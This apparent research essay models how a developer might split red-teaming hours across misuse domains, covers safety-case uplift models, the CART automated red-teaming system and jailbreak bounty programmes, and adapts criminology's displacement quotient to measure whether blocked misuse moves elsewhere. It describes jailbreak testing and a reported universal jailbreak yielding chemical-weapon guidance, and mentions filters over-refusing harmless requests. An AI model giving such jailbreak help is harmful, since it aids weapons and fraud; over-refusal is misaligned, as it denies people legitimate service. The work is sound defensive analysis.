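The expected loss is the product of the four rows above it. For cyberattack, that is 400 × 0.10 × 100 × 0.10 = 400. The example assumes engineers fix whatever the testers find, and each halving of the loss comes from halving the share of attackers who get through. Without red-teaming, the total expected loss is 1,100.

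The severity rule puts all 1,000 hours into biology. This halves the loss there five times, from 400 to 12.5, but the loss in the other three domains stays at 700.

Under the weakest-domain rule, red-teaming starts with fraud, expands to violence when both domains let 20% of attackers through, and expands to cyberattack when all three let 10% through. By the end, every domain lets 5% through, fraud has received 800 hours of red-teaming and biology none, and the total loss is 638.

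The marginal-return rule assigns 400 hours to biology, 300 to cyberattack, 200 to fraud and 100 to violence, which leaves a loss of 275 units. At that point, another hour in any domain would prevent about 0.35 units of loss. Cyberattack gets fewer hours than biology, even though its first hour prevents twice as much loss, because its loss falls faster, leaving less for later hours to prevent.

The table shows the loss under each rule in the base case and in two variations. In one, half of the attackers are mobile. In the other, the developer's damage estimate for biology is ten times too high, so a success there actually does 10,000 units of damage.

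| Rule | Hours: biology / cyber / fraud / violence | Loss, original estimates | Loss, half mobile | Loss, biology overestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No red-teaming | 0 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 1,100 | 1,100 | 740 |
| Severity | 1,000 / 0 / 0 / 0 | 713 | 732 | 701 |
| Weakest domain | 0 / 100 / 800 / 100 | 638 | 800 | 278 |
| Equal hours | 250 / 250 / 250 / 250 | 326 | 502 | 175 |
| Marginal return, original estimates | 400 / 300 / 200 / 100 | 275 | 446 | 185 |
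| Marginal return, allowing for mobility | 486 / 309 / 101 / 104 | – | 439 | – |
| Marginal return, corrected damage | 0 / 414 / 429 / 157 | – | – | 119 |

Splitting hours equally works surprisingly well. It requires no estimates, and it leaves only 51 units more than the marginal-return rule does when every estimate is right. When the biology estimate is wrong, an equal split does slightly better than a marginal-return split based on that estimate. These results depend on the invented numbers, and an equal split would probably waste far more with forty domains instead of four.

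Correcting the damage estimate changes the marginal-return split completely, and biology now gets no red-teaming effort. The severity and weakest-domain splits stay the same, because a successful biological attack still does the most damage and the damage estimate doesn't affect which safeguard is weakest.

For biology, underestimating the damage adds more to the loss than overestimating it. A developer who overestimates the damage tenfold has a loss of 185 instead of 119, or 66 more than necessary. If the original estimate is right and the developer cuts it to a tenth, the loss is 479 instead of 275, or 204 more.

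### When blocked attackers move

For the mobile column, half of the attackers blocked by a repair switch to another kind of harm. Those who came from biology then do a tenth as much damage as they would have done. Attackers from cyberattack and violence do half as much, and those from fraud do just as much. The net benefit of an hour is therefore

reduction in the original domain × (1 − m × r)

where *m* is the share of blocked attackers who switch and *r* is the damage they do afterwards, relative to the damage prevented. For fraud this factor is 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so half the benefit disappears. For biology it is 0.95. The marginal-return rule now requires the net reductions from one more hour to be equal.

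Fraud's share drops from 200 hours to 101, and most of the freed hours go to biology. But the new split lowers the loss only from 446 to 439. Mobility makes all the testing much less effective but doesn't change the best division very much. It also reverses the ranking of the two simpler rules, because the weakest-domain rule spends most of its hours on fraud.

If *m* × *r* is above 1, blocking attackers causes more harm than it prevents. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) proves a related result for a defender who divides a budget between detection and prevention. Detection reduces reversible losses but pushes attackers towards targets where the damage is permanent. Once attackers are capable enough, any spending on detection increases the total risk.

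The formula treats *r* as fixed, but red-teaming the domain attackers would switch to also lowers *r*. This matters most if attackers always pick their best option, as in the earlier two-domain example. The developer then has to assess the benefit of red-teaming all the equally attractive domains together.

Attackers can also pursue the same harm with a different model. If half the attackers in every domain can get equally good help from a rival's model, the best split is still 400, 300, 200 and 100 hours, but it prevents 413 units of loss instead of 825. The developer should move hours away from a domain only if its attackers can replace the model more easily than attackers in other domains, as scammers probably can.

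### Finding weaknesses and fixing them

Finding a weakness doesn't prevent any harm until someone repairs it. If the engineers in the example can only keep up with the findings from 600 hours of red-teaming, the other 400 hours just add to the list of unrepaired weaknesses. The developer would do better to spend some of the red-teaming money on hiring engineers.

Repairs also take more work in some domains than in others. Adding examples to a filter's training data may take an afternoon, while a new identity check can take months. The fairest way to compare domains is therefore by the harm prevented per hour of testing and repair combined. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses the same principle to rank software fixes by the risk they remove divided by their cost. A repair that stops one jailbreak from working in several domains should get credit for the harm prevented in all of them.

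Some jailbreak reports never reach the repair stage. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026), Barton-Cooper describes emailing SpaceXAI, then called xAI, in October 2025 about a universal jailbreak. The email included redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon, but the only reply was automated.

Red-teaming can be useful even if the flaws it finds aren't fixed, as long as it shows the developer that a model isn't ready for release. To judge that, the developer has to turn the testers' results into an estimate of risk.

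### How a safety case turns red-team hours into risk

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit Redwood Research, presents one for an imaginary developer. The developer wants to show that its model doesn't raise the risk of a large-scale harm above a chosen threshold. The attackers have little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and an attempt only counts if it takes more than two weeks.

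Red-teamers receive a set of harmful requests that represents the steps toward causing the harm. The developer records how long each person spends getting past the safeguards and how many requests they get answered. The developer also grades how helpful each answer is compared with the same model's answer without safeguards.

Account bans would interrupt the testing, so red-teamers keep their accounts and the developer adds to their time the delay a ban would have caused. A separate team estimates that delay by trying to get around the identity checks.

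The *uplift model* then estimates how many attackers would be willing to spend that much time. The expected damage per year is

R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here *a* is the number of attempts per year and *D* is the damage from a successful one. The function *f(t)* describes how much time attackers are willing to invest, and *p(t)* is the chance of success after investing time *t*. The uplift is R with the protected model minus R without the model.

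In this calculation, safeguards work by causing delay. If an attacker makes Q requests a day, *r* requests take r/Q days without safeguards. Getting past the safeguards takes another E(r) days, so the attacker reaches the same chance of success later:

p_protected(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 20 people a year begin an attempt, and anyone who gets 100 answers from the model has a 10% chance of success. Without safeguards, getting those answers takes 20 days, and ten people persist that long. Safeguards add 40 days, and only two people persist for all 60, so the safeguards deter eight attempts and reduce expected successes from 1 a year to 0.2. Suppose also that, if the model didn't exist, one person a year would persist long enough to have the same 10% chance. The existing risk is then 0.1 expected successes a year, so the model adds 0.1 with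 safeguards and 0.9 without them.

A developer could build a model like this for each domain and calculate how much another 100 hours of red-teaming and repair would reduce risk by increasing E(r). That would replace the guesses in the 1,000-hour example with estimates that people can at least check. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that red-teaming can already measure how hard a dangerous capability is to reach, but that relating this difficulty to overall risk needs more research.

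The result is conservative only if the red-teamers are at least as capable and motivated as the attackers. Clymer and colleagues propose paying contractors a bonus for breaking the safeguards and making sure the contractors own no shares in the developer. The testers could also search the internet for jailbreaks and buy them on black markets. Google DeepMind compensates for attackers' extra effort by, for example, telling its red team exactly how the safeguards work or making the safeguards easier to defeat.

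The hypothetical developer keeps testing after release and promises to correct any problem within a month. In one simulation, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards. Attempts take so long that the risk passes the threshold only after three months, so one month is fast enough. But if an attacker can do serious damage with a few answers in one afternoon, the developer has no time to react. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats to future work, so their method suits biological weapons much better than fraud or many cyberattacks.

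They call the uplift model "a toy model with highly uncertain parameters." It also leaves out displacement, so a deterred attacker is dropped from the calculation even if they go on to cause a different harm. Attackers who switch to a rival developer's model are easier to include, because the developer can count help from other models as part of the existing risk.

### Letting test results direct the next test

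To apply the marginal-return rule, a developer has to know how quickly testing yields results, which it can only learn by testing. It can instead start by testing every kind of harm a little, then adjust. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system, built at Microsoft Research, that does this across 12 risk categories. One AI model writes a test, the target model responds, and a third model judges the response. That judgment influences which category the system tests next.

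CART often chooses categories by Thompson sampling. For each category with *n* tests and *f* failures, it draws a random number from the distribution Beta(f + 1, n − f + 1), then runs the next test in the category with the highest draw. Draws for a category with 4 failures in 10 tests average about 0.4. Draws for a category with one test and no failures average about 0.33, but they vary more, so they are higher than the first category's about 36% of the time. CART therefore concentrates on known weaknesses while still testing categories it has barely tried.

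In one run of 99 tests, the first 12 covered each category once and found no failures. The first failure came in the 13th test, so someone who stopped after one test per category would have reported no problems. Of the 87 tests after the first round, 58 (67%) went to the two weakest categories.

Zhang and colleagues compared CART with fixed benchmark prompts on seven models. CART found a higher rate of failures for every model with an available comparison. The gap was largest when the models used tools, and the fixed prompts exposed almost no failures in those tests.

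The failure rate also depended heavily on the attacking model. With Kimi K2.6 as the target, tests written by GPT-5.5 found failures 58% of the time on average, while the averages for the other six attacking models ranged from 13% to 26%. A developer who tests with a weak attacking model could easily mistake a low failure rate for strong safeguards.

These rates show what CART found, not how often the models fail in ordinary use. Zhang and colleagues don't give confidence intervals or isolate how much of the gain came from choosing categories well. CART also rewrites prompts, which could explain much of the improvement.

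A more basic limitation for a developer trying to prevent misuse is that CART's sampling formula accounts for the number of failures but not their severity, so it behaves like a weakest-domain rule with some exploration. In one set of tests, most of the effort went to overconfident answers and to errors that build on earlier errors. A developer could multiply each draw by the expected damage of a failure, which would bring CART closer to the marginal-return rule.

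### What companies test and pay for

OpenAI has chosen outside testers to suit what each system can do. According to Ahmad and colleagues, it prioritised natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, but gave more weight to misinformation and bias for the image generator DALL-E 3.

Cyber became a priority again in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened protections against cyber misuse and unauthorised actions by the model. Astra was the first model to reach OpenAI's highest level of concern for cyber capability. It refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison may overstate Astra's improvement, because OpenAI builds at least some of its jailbreak tests from attacks designed to defeat its earlier models.

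Rewards for outside researchers also show what companies consider important. In July, OpenAI (2026) doubled its reward for a universal biology jailbreak from $25,000 to $50,000 and made the programme ongoing. In March, OpenAI (2026) had launched a public reward programme for safety problems, such as hijacked AI agents and ways around account bans, but it excludes jailbreaks. SecurityWeek reports that its top reward is $7,500.

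Barton-Cooper and Gleave compared the reporting routes that the main developers offered in August 2026. Together with OpenAI's own terms, their account gives this picture:

| Developer | Biological and related weapons | Cyber | Other jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paid, by application, with a confidentiality agreement | No standing jailbreak programme | Occasional private campaigns |
| Anthropic | Paid, by application, with a confidentiality agreement | Open to anyone, unpaid, no confidentiality agreement | No comparable programme |
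| Google DeepMind, Meta, SpaceXAI | Excluded from disclosure programmes | Excluded | Excluded |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure, more than the severity of the risk, explains why Anthropic's cyber programme is so much more open than its biology one. Anthropic opened the cyber programme after the US government intervened over Claude Fable 5. The two also argue that developers who grade jailbreaks themselves have an incentive to understate how severe the jailbreaks are. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper reports jailbreaks to companies and Gleave's FAR.AI tests models for them. However, the gaps in the table don't depend on their view of developers' motives.

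The $50,000 and $7,500 programmes reward different discoveries, and a universal biology jailbreak may take far longer to find, so the difference doesn't mean that OpenAI considers biology almost seven times as important. A bounty pays only for success, so many hours of unsuccessful searching can go unpaid. That makes bounties attractive for well-protected domains, provided that skilled people are willing to take part.

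### Concentrating on catastrophes or protecting everything a little

Biological weapons should probably get more than an equal share of red-teaming time, because a developer can't wait for a successful attack to reveal a weakness. In the 1,000-hour example, underestimating the damage from biological weapons was about three times as bad as overestimating it. Deep testing also takes time. The UK AI Security Institute's experts needed more than seven hours to find one biological jailbreak, so a developer that gave every domain five hours might find no jailbreak in the best-protected one.

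The first hours of red-teaming in a neglected domain tend to be the most productive. Fraud and harassment already hurt people every day, while estimates for biological attacks depend on events that have rarely or never happened. A developer that has never tested a domain can't know whether it deserves more attention. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want reporting programmes to run all year and cover a wide range of harms, instead of opening for a month or two to test one narrow problem.

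Reserving a small minimum of hours for every domain risks little. In one version of the example, the developer believes attacks in biology do only a tenth of the original damage and gives biology no hours. Reserving 50 hours for it anyway would raise the total loss by only 2 units if that belief is right, but would lower the loss by 55 units if it is wrong.

The same reasoning applies to reserving hours for unlisted harms. Reserving 100 of the 1,000 hours raises the loss in the four listed domains from 275 to 312. This is worthwhile if the developer expects those hours to prevent more than 37 units of harm elsewhere.

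A sensible plan would therefore screen every domain, give each a small minimum of expert time, and allocate the rest according to marginal return. Most of the remaining hours may well go to weapons and cyberattacks. The minimum only has to be large enough to show whether the estimates for a domain are badly wrong. For a well-protected domain, that could take several days.

### Mistakes in choosing and counting tests

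Developers can end up testing whatever is easiest to score. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get answers to all ten questions in a set, which gives a clear pass or fail. It is much harder to decide whether a conversation about a dating profile helped a scammer. In a check of one CART run, six other AI models fully accepted the original judgments in 97.5% of reviews overall, but in only 89.7% of reviews about whether a model had expressed the right degree of uncertainty. A domain that is hard to score may need expert graders before more red-teamers.

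Judging a team by its number of findings creates another bad incentive. If testers find a weakness in the fraud safeguards every two hours and one in the biological safeguards every 40, the team would spend all 1,000 hours on fraud and report 500 weaknesses. With the example's numbers, the remaining loss would be 906, more than three times the loss under the marginal-return rule. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* gives a similar case from ordinary software. An update to a widely used encryption library repaired fewer flaws on fewer machines than an operating-system update, but it removed more risk because attackers could reach those machines from the internet.

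Anthropic's draft scale for cyber jailbreaks is one way to weight findings. It scores how much capability a jailbreak adds, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers can discover it. The total determines a level from 0 to 4, except that a jailbreak that adds no capability is always level 0. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below, so ten minor findings could matter less than one critical finding. But the scale covers only cyber and can't be used to compare a cyber jailbreak with one for fraud.

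A repair can also appear successful because the model now refuses harmless requests. Suppose a new fraud filter prevents 20 units of harm a year but does 15 units of harm to banks and charities by blocking their genuine messages, for a net benefit of 5. If the same effort on cyber would prevent 8 units with hardly any false alarms, the cyber work should come first, even though the fraud filter stops more crime.

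OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra, tested without its filters, handled harmful requests more safely than earlier models and refused fewer harmless ones. But OpenAI expected the cyber safeguards in the complete system to create more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted. Developers therefore need to test harmless requests on the finished product and repeat those tests whenever they change a filter.

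## Checking afterwards whether misuse fell or moved

A developer can test a new filter before releasing it, but can only find out afterwards what blocked attackers do instead. By then it may be too late to collect the right data, so an evaluator has to decide beforehand where else to look for misuse. Weisburd and Green (1995), in *Measuring Immediate Spatial Displacement*, argued that conventional evaluations are poor at detecting displacement, partly because researchers design them to pick up a measure's main effect.

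### What to measure before the change

The COPS Office's *Analyzing Crime Displacement and Diffusion*, a guide for American police, recommends counting crimes in three areas before and after a measure is introduced. The first is the area the measure targets. The second, the *buffer*, is where offenders would most plausibly go instead. The third, the *control*, should be somewhere that neither the measure nor the displaced offenders will reach, so that it shows how crime would have changed without the measure. The target, buffer and control don't have to be places. If a city gates its alleys to keep burglars away from back doors, the buffer could be burglaries through front doors.

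Chemical weapons are an obvious buffer for a developer about to strengthen its biological safeguards, because a group that wants mass casualties might accept either kind of weapon. The control could be a kind of misuse that such a group wouldn't switch to, such as writing fake product reviews. The developer should also list the rival models that blocked users are most likely to try, although it will need other companies' help to measure misuse of those models.

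The buffer has to include more than one narrow kind of chemical request, or it would miss most of the people who moved. But if it included every other kind of harmful request, 50 displaced users would go unnoticed among many thousands.

The developer should count accounts that got at least one harmful answer rather than blocked requests, since one person who runs into a new filter may send the same request 20 times. It should also link accounts that share payment details or an identity document, so that a banned user who returns doesn't count as a new person. It needs these counts for equal periods before and after the change, and again later, because displacement can take time to appear.

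### The weighted displacement quotient

Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, combined the three pairs of counts into a *weighted displacement quotient*, or WDQ. Let *P*, *B* and *C* be the counts in the protected area, the buffer and the control, with 0 for before and 1 for after:

WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (P₁/C₁ − P₀/C₀)

The denominator is negative if the protected area improved relative to the control. If it isn't negative, the intervention had no visible success, and there is no point in looking for displacement. The numerator is the same calculation for the buffer. If both areas improved relative to the control, both numbers are negative and the quotient is positive.

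| WDQ | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | The buffer improved more than the protected area |
| Between 0 and 1 | The buffer improved, but less than the protected area |
| Between 0 and −1 | Some crime moved, but less than the measure prevented |
| Below −1 | The buffer got worse by more than the protected area improved |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* applies this to a poor neighbourhood in Lancashire, England, where police and their partners improved lighting and fencing, enforced housing law and worked with young people. Crimes there fell from 207 to 110. In the buffer they fell from 178 to 157, while in the control they rose from 308 to 318. The quotient is

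(157/318 − 178/308) / (110/318 − 207/308) = −0.084 / −0.326 = 0.26

so the buffer improved about a quarter as much as the neighbourhood itself. (The Center prints 0.411, which doesn't follow from its own counts.)

To turn this into a number of crimes, an evaluator can assume that crime in both areas would otherwise have risen by 3.2%, as it did in the control. There would then have been about 214 crimes in the neighbourhood and 184 in the buffer. The actual counts were lower by 104 in the neighbourhood and 27 in the buffer, a total reduction of about 131.

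The quotient doesn't show how much of this could be chance. Wheeler and Ratcliffe (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, therefore add up the changes instead of dividing them, and compare the buffer with its own control area. Lancashire had no second control area, so Wheeler and Ratcliffe invented one in which crime fell from 150 to 140. With that control, the estimated total reduction is 118 crimes, with a 95% confidence interval from 40 to 196. The buffer accounts for only 11 of the 118, with a standard error of 25. The project very probably reduced crime, but its apparent benefit to the surrounding area could easily be chance.

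The WDQ can mislead when its denominator is close to zero. *Crime Diffusion and Displacement* (Ratcliffe and Breen, 2011) evaluated seven weeks of extra patrols in Camden, New Jersey. During the patrols, violent crime rose by 7.7% in the target area and 6.6% in the rest of the city, and fell by 53.8% in the buffer. The WDQ was −108.5. Someone who looked only at the WDQ scale would conclude that the patrols had caused enormous displacement, even though violence in the buffer had fallen.

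The choice of period can also change the answer. *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement* (Cahill, 2011) studied violent crime around rebuilt public housing in Milwaukee. With 15 months on each side of the main construction period, the WDQ was −0.396 in a ring close to the site and −1.423 in one further out. The second figure suggests that displacement to the outer ring exceeded the reduction at the site. With 18 months on each side, the figures were 0.105 and −0.018, or almost no effect on either ring. A developer that picks its period after seeing the data could report whichever result it prefers.

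### A biological filter, with invented numbers

Suppose a developer strengthens its biological filter and counts the accounts that got a harmful answer in the quarters before and after. The "expected" column assumes each category would have grown by 25%, as the control did.

| Category | Before | After | Expected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological (protected) | 200 | 100 | 250 | −150 |
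| Chemical (buffer) | 100 | 150 | 125 | +25 |
| Fake reviews (control) | 1,000 | 1,250 | – | – |

The quotient is

(150/1,250 − 100/1,000) / (100/1,250 − 200/1,000) = 0.02 / −0.12 = −0.17

For every six accounts that stopped getting biological help, about one more than expected got chemical help. The net reduction is 125 accounts. Half of the observed rise in chemical help came from growth in the model's total use. Without the control, the developer would have seen only that 100 fewer accounts got biological help and 50 more got chemical help, and might have concluded that half of the misuse had moved.

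Even the extra 25 may be due to chance. If accounts turn up independently of each other, that figure has a standard error of about 18, so the true number could be anywhere from zero to around 60. If one person runs ten of the accounts, the uncertainty is larger.

The quotient also counts every account as equally harmful. Many of the 200 people who got a biological answer were probably curious or enjoyed beating the filter, and the few who meant to hurt someone may have reacted differently. Counting only serious attackers wouldn't solve this. Wheeler and Ratcliffe show that with about five crimes in each area, a reduction has to exceed 12 to stand out from chance, but the protected area can drop by five at most. A before-and-after count on one company's model is therefore unlikely to show what a handful of would-be bioterrorists did next.

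### What spoils the result

The control corrects for growth only if all the categories would have grown at the same rate. Suppose a promotion brings in many online sellers, and accounts getting fake reviews rise to 1,500 instead of 1,250. The WDQ becomes zero, although nothing about the chemical requests has changed. A developer can check for this by seeing whether the categories usually rose and fell together over several earlier quarters.

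A control that receives displaced users biases the evaluation more. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Examine displacement to other targets, tactics and crime types* gives the example of a shopping centre that protects women over 60 from purse thieves. If the thieves switch to women aged 45 to 59 and the evaluator uses those women as the control, the rise in thefts from them makes the protection look more effective than it was. Thefts of men's wallets would be a safer comparison.

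The same mistake could hide almost complete displacement in the biological example. Suppose the developer uses explosives as the control, and accounts getting help with explosives rise from 400 to 600. Growth explains 100 of the extra accounts, and the other 100 belong to people the biological filter blocked. The true net reduction is 150 − 25 − 100 = 25 accounts. But the calculation counts the whole 50% rise as normal growth, so it gives a WDQ of zero and a reduction of 200.

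A change in detection can look like displacement. Recorded drug crime in Camden's target area rose by 81% during the patrols, largely because police mostly record drug offences that they discover themselves, and more officers were there to discover them. If the developer's new detector finds 20% more of the chemical accounts than the old one, the count will be 150 instead of the expected 125, even if no attackers have moved. The developer can avoid this by running the same detector on saved conversations from both periods. It also has to leave the chemical safeguards unchanged in the meantime, because a second filter could itself cause chemical misuse to fall.

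No choice of control can account for people who leave the developer's service. If 90 of the 150 missing biological accounts belong to people who now run an open-weight model at home, the developer still calculates a WDQ of −0.17 and a net reduction of 125, but the real reduction is at most 35.

### Who holds the data

| Data | Holder | Public in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests and bans by harm domain | Each developer | Mostly overall totals and selected cases |
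| Links between repeat accounts | Each developer | Not routinely |
| Reports shared between companies | The companies involved | General descriptions only |
| Incident databases built on news reports | OECD and others | Yes |
| Crime reports | Police and banks | Totals, usually without any record of AI use |

The published totals are of little use for measuring displacement. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, almost eight times the 1.45 million reported for the previous half-year. The increase could reflect more misuse, more users, better detection or stricter enforcement of rules unrelated to dangerous requests. In August 2025, Anthropic described its figure as bans for Usage Policy violations, but the newer figures also cover breaches of its terms of service and supported-region rules. The totals don't separate biology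 from fraud, so nobody outside the company can use them to calculate a WDQ.

Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) accompanies figures in a standard European format, which could make companies' numbers easier to compare, though only for the services the Act covers. OpenAI publishes case reports, and the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025) lists several from February 2024 to June 2025. These reports describe campaigns that OpenAI caught and chose to write about, so a rise in their number might only mean that OpenAI had hired more investigators.

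Companies have to compare records to follow someone from one hosted model to another. In March 2025, members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to share information about threats, weaknesses in their models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. That November, the Future of Life Institute found it unclear how they were using the agreement. The Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026 reported that members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks and information about security vulnerabilities. The exchange is confidential, and the update contains no figures on attackers who switched models.

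The agreement is more useful for repairing safeguards than for measuring displacement. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, published in May 2026, the pilot covers Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It doesn't include SpaceXAI or the Chinese developers, some of whose models a blocked attacker would be most likely to try. The Forum wants to add other companies, but it deliberately keeps the scope narrow. It defines threats as attempts to break into or manipulate models, so an ordinary scammer who loses an account may not count as one. Members are allowed to use the information they receive for safety research, which might make it possible to study displacement.

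Companies could run such a study without publishing anyone's name. One company could give another coded identifiers for the accounts it had banned, and the second could report how many matching accounts opened in the following two months. The second company would have to leave out people who already had an account there and compare the count with an earlier period, since some would have joined anyway. The count would miss people who used new payment details, and the companies would need a lawful way to share the identifiers.

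Incident databases cover more companies but depend on publicity. The OECD's *Boko Haram Uses AI Chatbots to Enhance Bomb-Making and Attack Tactics* is an entry in a public monitor that uses AI to summarise and classify news articles. The entry's summary lists two chatbots, ChatGPT and Gemini, although former Boko Haram members named six. If journalists lose interest in a subject, the number of entries can fall while misuse continues.

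Police and bank records include victims regardless of which model the criminal used, so they can cover harm from downloaded models that no company monitors. If a developer strengthens its scam filter and the number of scam victims doesn't change, the scammers may have switched models, or the filtered model may never have helped them much. The developer's own records could help to tell which. Biological attacks are so rare that the most likely number in any year is zero, with or without the safeguard.
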